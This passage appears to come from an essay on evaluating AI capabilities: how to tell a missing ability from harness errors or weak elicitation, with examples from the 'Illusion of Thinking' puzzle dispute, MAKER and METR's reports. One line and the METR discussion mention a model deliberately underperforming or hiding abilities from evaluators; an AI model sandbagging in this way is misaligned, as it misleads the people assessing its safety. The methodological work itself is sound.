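The definition also changes the diagnosis. The first row shows a real limitation of the original product, but an elicitation failure if only the model is being assessed. Kirgis and colleagues make a similar point about token limits: a tight limit makes the score wrong if the test is supposed to measure general hacking ability. The score is still right for the particular combination of model, scaffold and budget tested, though it may not apply to others.

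*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines ability by the probability of success within a fixed computing budget. Tasks with a probability close to zero are out of reach, tasks above a chosen threshold are within the model's ability, and the rest are in between. This definition replaces "reasonable effort" with a number, though a finite run of failures can't show that a probability is zero. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) looks for a consistent pattern across groups of similar tasks and calls a single failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis". Testing a group of tasks protects against a fault in one task, but not against a scaffold bug that affects them all.

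### What psychologists do about failed tests

Psychologists have long had this problem with infants and animals. They distinguish competence, what a creature knows or can do in principle, from performance, what it does in a test. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should make the same distinction for machines.

Researchers suspected that babies drop their toys because they control their hands poorly, not because they know nothing about gravity, so they designed a test that didn't need hands. Babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, which suggests that they expected the objects to fall. Researchers also suspected that the shape of the vocal tract kept chimpanzees from speaking, so they taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone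 concludes only that we "might feel safer" in saying that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. The experiment removed one obstacle, but others could still explain Nim's failure.

Firestone also describes a machine failure that seems to be real. Nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. There were only two possible answers, so a poor choice of labels couldn't explain the result, and the researchers had ruled out differences in how sharply people and machines see.

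Millière and Rathkopf apply the distinction to language models. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that every failure on a test of an ability shows that the ability is missing. One of their examples is a dispute about analogies between strings of letters. Models did well with the normal alphabet and worse with a shuffled one, and some researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. Unless counting is part of reasoning by analogy, the failure is not evidence that the models lack that ability.

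In another of their examples, the obstacle is inside the network. A small model trained on a type of arithmetic had learned a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier interfered until further training removed them. A new prompt or scaffold might not have helped. Millière and Rathkopf would say that the competence was already there. Harding and Sharadin define a model by its parameters, so for them the further training produced a different model, and the earlier one may have lacked the ability. Knowing everything about the network would not settle this disagreement.

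### What remains when the listed causes are gone

An evaluator diagnoses a missing ability by elimination. If the environment works, the grader accepts correct answers, the instructions are complete and the scaffold relays messages correctly, the evaluator concludes that the model lacks the ability. This reasoning is sound only if those checks cover every other possible cause of the failure.

Suppose that before running any probes, an evaluator gives a 20% probability to a missing ability, 70% to the harness errors and elicitation failures on the list, and 10% to causes nobody has thought of. If the probes then rule out everything on the list, the probability of a missing ability rises to 67% and that of an unlisted cause to 33%. An evaluator who had left out the unlisted causes would report a 100% probability that the ability is missing.

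Checking the listed causes again can't change those odds. Trying new harnesses can, if some of them happen to avoid the unlisted cause. Suppose each new harness has a 30% chance of avoiding it and letting a capable model pass. The table shows the probability of a missing ability after more failures. In the last column, half of the unlisted causes affect every harness the evaluator would think of building:

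| Further harnesses, all failed | Every unlisted cause is avoidable | Half of them affect every harness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 85% | 75% |
| 5 | 92% | 77% |
| 10 | 99% | 80% |

In the last column, the probability can never exceed 80%. Ten scaffolds by the same team, all with the same token limit, may therefore be weaker evidence than three by people who work differently. The 10% for unlisted causes is also a guess, and it probably can't be measured directly. It could be roughly estimated from how often similar tasks that looked impossible turned out to be possible in a later harness.

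### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A well-known argument in 2025 shows how such a list can be incomplete. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), mostly at Apple, tested that year's reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that could be made steadily larger. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each size, and a program checked every move.

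In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *N* disks, this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. In another, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

The models solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero on puzzles above a certain size. Near that size, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities".

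Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the tests. The most damaging objection was that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, yet Shojaee and colleagues had recorded a failure each time a model didn't solve it. Trying to write a reference solution would have exposed the fault.

Lawsen's objection about output limits is weaker, because most models collapsed before nine disks, when the solution was still far below the limit of 64,000 tokens. At roughly ten tokens per move, the solution takes about 2,600 tokens for eight disks, 41,000 for 12 and 82,000 for 13. An earlier draft assumed that models rewrite the whole list at every step, which would have put the limit at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse. Commenters pointed out that the models don't do this. Lawsen then argued that the models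 were choosing to stop early, and quoted one that said it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

Shojaee and colleagues answered in a revised version, which dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They noted that models mostly failed River Crossing from three pairs upward, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. I find this convincing, because a model that was only cutting its answer short would have made correct moves until it stopped.

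### Writing the procedure and carrying it out

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. The models did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen didn't run enough trials for a firm result. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are well known and probably in the training data, so writing one doesn't test step-by-step reasoning. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size as without it.

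Both results can be correct because they concern different abilities. The models could write down the procedure but couldn't reliably carry out hundreds of steps of it in text. Even a model that gets each move right 99% of the time, with independent errors, has only a 28% chance of completing the 127 moves for seven disks, an 8% chance for eight disks, and almost none for ten. This looks like a collapse in ability even though the model is equally good at every move. A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, however, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error earlier with 12 disks than with ten.

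### Follow-up tests with other harnesses

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To rule out the output limit as the cause of failure, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and started each request from the latest position. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and struggled from four disks. They mostly made legal moves but got stuck in loops.

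The model did much better on River Crossing puzzles that have a solution. It reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. The hardest puzzle was much smaller, with five pairs and a boat that holds three, and has very few valid solutions.

This doesn't show that unsolvable puzzles caused all the original River Crossing failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two, while the models in the Apple study had already failed at three pairs with the same size of boat. Those puzzles were solvable, so that difference probably comes from the model. The puzzles with 100 pairs also used a larger boat, which makes them easier.

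In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that they had used language models to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They found that fairly small models without special reasoning training were good enough. Before that result, an evaluator could reasonably have concluded that 2025 models were unable to carry out long Tower of Hanoi solutions, because neither supplying the method nor splitting up the task had helped.

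Their system, MAKER, asks for one move at a time and shows the model only what it needs for that move. It discards replies with warning signs, such as a badly formatted answer, and keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote is correct with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

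With *p* = 0.99, the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves is about 34% with a lead of three votes and about 99% with a lead of four. The same model without voting would probably fail at eight disks.

MAKER may not have revealed an ability that the models already had. Meyerson and colleagues describe it as solving a problem that no single agent can. Harding and Sharadin suggest that when a scaffold links many model calls in complex ways, it makes sense to treat the combined system as a new model. On that view, the underlying model may still be unable to solve the puzzle, even though MAKER shows that people can use such a model to get it solved. For a dangerous task, what people can get done with the model would matter more than whether the model can do it alone.

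A later study of the same kind, *LEAD* (2026), asks the model for both its next move and the resulting position. The researchers can then tell whether the model chose a bad move or lost track of the pieces, which is more useful than diagnosing a general failure to reason.

### When evaluators couldn't set an upper limit

In 2024, METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini on autonomy and AI research tasks. The models did no better than the best public model METR had already tested, but METR said it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". The models seemed good at reasoning and planning, and small changes to the scaffold had improved their results substantially. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and the evaluators had only brief access to the models. A team member later estimated, based on earlier models, that about half of the failures the team called spurious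 could be fixed with a little effort.

The pattern of failures was a reason for doubt here. If a few days' work on the scaffold keeps producing new passes, the evaluator is probably not near the limit of what the model can do. It is more believable that the evaluator has reached that limit when several teams have worked for months without producing a new pass.

More recent evaluators describe the same difficulty. AISI writes that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would let the model solve more tasks, or how much each unit of work would add. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug in METR's task suite HCAST that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also describe agents as under-elicited on τ-bench Airline, although the cause was faulty tasks, which are harness errors.

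In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), models either answered logic puzzles directly or worked on them by making moves, checking the board and correcting themselves. On the same 84 puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning rose from 28.6% to 33.3% when it could check its work, while a model without extended reasoning gained 30 points. The same poor score on direct answers can therefore be slightly or far below what a model would score if it could check its work.

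A model may also underperform deliberately, and new harnesses won't necessarily stop it.

### Is a limited claim enough?

An evaluator can avoid the problem of untried harnesses by limiting the claim to what was tested. A hypothetical example would be: "Two engineers spent three weeks on elicitation. In two scaffolds, with 60 runs per task and up to 10 million tokens per run, the model completed none of these 20 tasks, and the reference solutions passed in every session." Someone could check every part of this claim, and it would still be true if the model later passed in a third scaffold.

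For many decisions that is enough. A company choosing an agent to handle its invoices only needs to know how the agent performs in the scaffold the company will use. Safety evaluators often need to know whether people with realistic time, skill and money could get the model to do something harmful. If the evaluators were more skilled and better funded than those people and still failed, that is good evidence that those people would fail too, even though a perfect scaffold might exist.

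Harding and Sharadin suggest that the evaluator narrow the claim further by holding fixed whatever the user won't be able to change. Someone using a model through a website can usually change only the prompt, so a scaffold like MAKER that needs direct access doesn't affect what that person can do there. If a filter blocks every harmful answer, the model may still have the ability in general but lack it in that setting. This argument fails if the developer publishes the model's parameters, because anyone can then remove the filter, build a new scaffold or train the model further.

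By 2025, METR was more willing to set limits. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max treated benchmark results as rough upper estimates of what the model could do in the real world, because agents had been improving fairly smoothly and rarely did as well on real work as on benchmarks. This limit applies to practical impact, and a better scaffold could still raise the benchmark score. METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI that training hadn't encouraged the model to hide relevant information and that nobody had artificially suppressed the abilities in question.

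The main objection to limited claims is that many people may attack a model after its release, and together they can make far more attempts than any evaluator. An evaluator can allow for this by reporting how the success rate changes with effort, as well as the rate at one level of effort. Kirgis and colleagues cite work in which hacking agents kept improving by a similar amount each time their token budget was multiplied. If the last tenfold increase in budget added five points to the success rate, a reader can guess what the next one might add, though a new scaffold could still produce a jump. If the model never passes at any budget, there is no trend to extend, so the evaluator would have to measure one on easier tasks and assume the hard tasks behave similarly.
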